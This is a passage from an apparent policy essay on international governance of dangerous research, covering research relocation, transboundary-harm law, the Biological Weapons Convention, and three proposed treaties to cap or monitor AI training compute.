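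Stem cell research provides better evidence. In August 2001, President Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) found that American output then fell 35–40% below expected levels. It recovered after a few years, partly through collaborations with scientists abroad. The restriction therefore seems to have moved some research abroad, but much of the effect was temporary. An outright ban, rather than a limit on funding, might have driven more scientists away.

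There seems to be no comparable study of gain-of-function research. A virologist cannot easily move, because she needs a suitable laboratory, trained staff and permits to ship samples. An AI company can move its work much faster by renting computers abroad, but only a few countries have enough advanced chips for frontier training. California's leading developers do not appear to have left since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. This is weak evidence of how they would react to a licence or a ban, because SB 53 requires much less of them.

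A country can discourage relocation by applying its law to its citizens wherever they work. The American statute against biological weapons already does this. A licensing law could do the same, but prosecutors would usually need the other country's help to collect evidence or arrest anyone.

### What international law already requires

States must take reasonable care to prevent activities on their territory from causing significant harm in other states. In the best-known early case, decided in 1941, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged farmland in Washington State. In 2001, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote draft articles on this duty that expressly cover activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Under the articles, a state must require prior authorisation for a hazardous activity, have its risks assessed, and notify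 the states it might affect. An experiment with a potential pandemic virus might affect every state, so all of them would have to be notified.

The articles are not a treaty, although they partly reflect binding law. They cover only harm from an activity's "physical consequences", which fits an escaped virus better than a computer program. The duty is to take care, so a state that had regulated a laboratory well might not be responsible if a virus escaped anyway. Enforcement is even harder, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States, China and Russia have not given general consent.

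The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has nearly 190 members. It bans developing, producing or keeping biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose, it does not prohibit a dangerous flu experiment that scientists do for public health, however badly they contain the virus.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military facility killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

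Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated an inspection protocol during the 1990s, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch violators and would expose military and commercial secrets. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN that his administration would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance. Members have also been discussing verification in a working group. Neither effort appears to have produced binding inspections by December 2026.

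Treaty law on climate intervention at sea is also incomplete. In 2012, a company dumped about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the ocean off western Canada to make plankton grow. The next year, members of the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, adopted an amendment that would ban ocean fertilisation except for legitimate scientific research with a permit. The amendment would let members add other marine techniques to its rules later, but it would not cover spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Two-thirds of members must accept it before it takes effect, and only a handful appear to have done so.

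### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They note that experts disagree about the probability but generally accept that it is not zero. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. In their view, this is a general principle of international law, so it binds even states that never signed a treaty on AI. Human rights law separately obliges states to protect life. They argue that this obligation, combined with the precautionary principle, requires states to regulate a threat to everyone's life before anyone has proved that it is real.

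The weakest premise is that the precautionary principle binds every state on every subject. Wilson cites a count of at least 20 definitions, and treaties use the principle in different ways. The UN climate convention states only that uncertainty should not be an excuse for inaction, while the treaty on trade in endangered species requires governments that are uncertain to act in the interest of the species. This suggests that states have accepted precaution subject by subject, and they have not yet done so for AI. In 1998, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether the principle was part of general international law. In 2011, an international tribunal saw a trend toward making it part of that law, in an opinion about seabed mining.

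The argument from the right to life is stronger and may not depend on the precautionary principle. The UN committee that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights interprets the right to life as covering reasonably foreseeable threats. A claimant could argue that extinction from AI is foreseeable because leading developers have publicly warned of it. The United States is a party to the covenant, but China has signed but not ratified it.

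Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, the duty they describe does not specify what a state has to do. A government could make companies publish safety reports and say that this is enough to comply, and nobody could easily prove otherwise. The argument might still help someone suing her own government in a national court, or a diplomat trying to open negotiations on a treaty with definite rules.

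### Three proposed treaties

Wilson's regime, published in 2013, would cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI under one treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that covers only AI and would limit the computation used for training. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a longer draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead and which would also restrict some AI research. None of the three is in force, and no government appears to have formally proposed any of them.

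| | Wilson | Miotti | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is banned | Technologies or experiments that a body of experts finds too dangerous | AI systems above 10²⁴ operations, and human-level AI of any size | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify |
| Who verifies | International inspectors, under the body of experts | States report their own hardware; they would negotiate an agency later | A technical body that tracks chips and monitors how people use them |
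| What happens on breach | Fines and court orders; governments pay for damage caused by poor regulation | No fixed penalty; states negotiate over disputes and report suspected violations to the Security Council | Measures that range from sanctions to sabotage or destruction of computing equipment |

Wilson would give his body of experts the most discretion. It could act whenever there were "reasonable grounds for concern", and would-be developers of the technology would then have to rebut those grounds. Laboratories above a certain level of danger would register internationally, give notice of regulated work and open their records. An international court might hear complaints from ordinary citizens, much as the European Court of Human Rights does.

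Member states could vote to overrule the experts. They could also extend the treaty to a new technology by a majority or two-thirds vote, which would bind even the states that voted against it. Wilson takes this idea from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. But under that treaty, a two-thirds vote can only change the limits on chemicals that members have already agreed to control. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state can refuse to ratify. A major power would be very reluctant to let other states outlaw its next important industry, or to open its military laboratories to inspectors.

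Wilson's best argument for joining a treaty is that rules binding every country would remove the fear of falling behind a less careful rival. That would appeal to a government that trusted the inspections. In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) acknowledge that many countries are tired of treaties. Some lack the staff to administer more of them, and others dislike international law or do not want to pay for it. Wilson and Baum think persuading enough governments might take relentless campaigning, an imminent threat or a catastrophe.

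Miotti proposes a much clearer but drastic rule. The cap is only about three times the roughly 3 × 10²³ operations OpenAI used to train GPT-3, released in 2020. The draft bans possession and use as well as development, so companies would have to withdraw today's leading models, and anyone who had downloaded the largest Llama 3.1 model would have to delete it. Armed forces would have to comply too. A government that now uses such models in its economy and defence would lose a great deal as soon as it joined.

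Enforcement is the draft's weak point. A state that wanted to cheat could leave a data centre out of its report, and outside investigators could not enter the country until members agreed on a procedure. Governments might accept some of the smaller provisions more readily, such as a hotline between leaders and regular tests of whether they can stop a training run quickly. These would be useful even to countries that refused the cap.

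The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft assumes that the United States and China do not trust each other. Countries would have to declare any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and let the technical body monitor it. This threshold makes sense because a cluster of that size would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, so countries would give up much less by joining this agreement than by joining Miotti's treaty.

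The draft agreement would ban research because better training methods would eventually let someone build a dangerous model on a cluster too small to track. This ban is also the hardest part to verify, and the draft relies on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and contact with the relatively few people who have the necessary skills. In the United States, a ban on publishing algorithms would probably count as a prior restraint. A government might also fear that a rival would use a false accusation as an excuse to attack its data centres. The drafters admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. It could appear if both governments believed that whoever won the race would lose control of the result, because each would then gain from stopping as long as it could check that the other had stopped too.

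The Carnegie Endowment (2024) doubts that a single global institution will govern AI and expects several overlapping ones instead. States could build such a system piece by piece, for example with one agreement on tracking chips and another on reporting accidents. DNA screening has developed roughly this way. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes an international technical standard from 2024 that any country can write into its own law but need not. Such a standard is much easier to agree on than a treaty, but a country that wants to attract less careful laboratories can ignore it.
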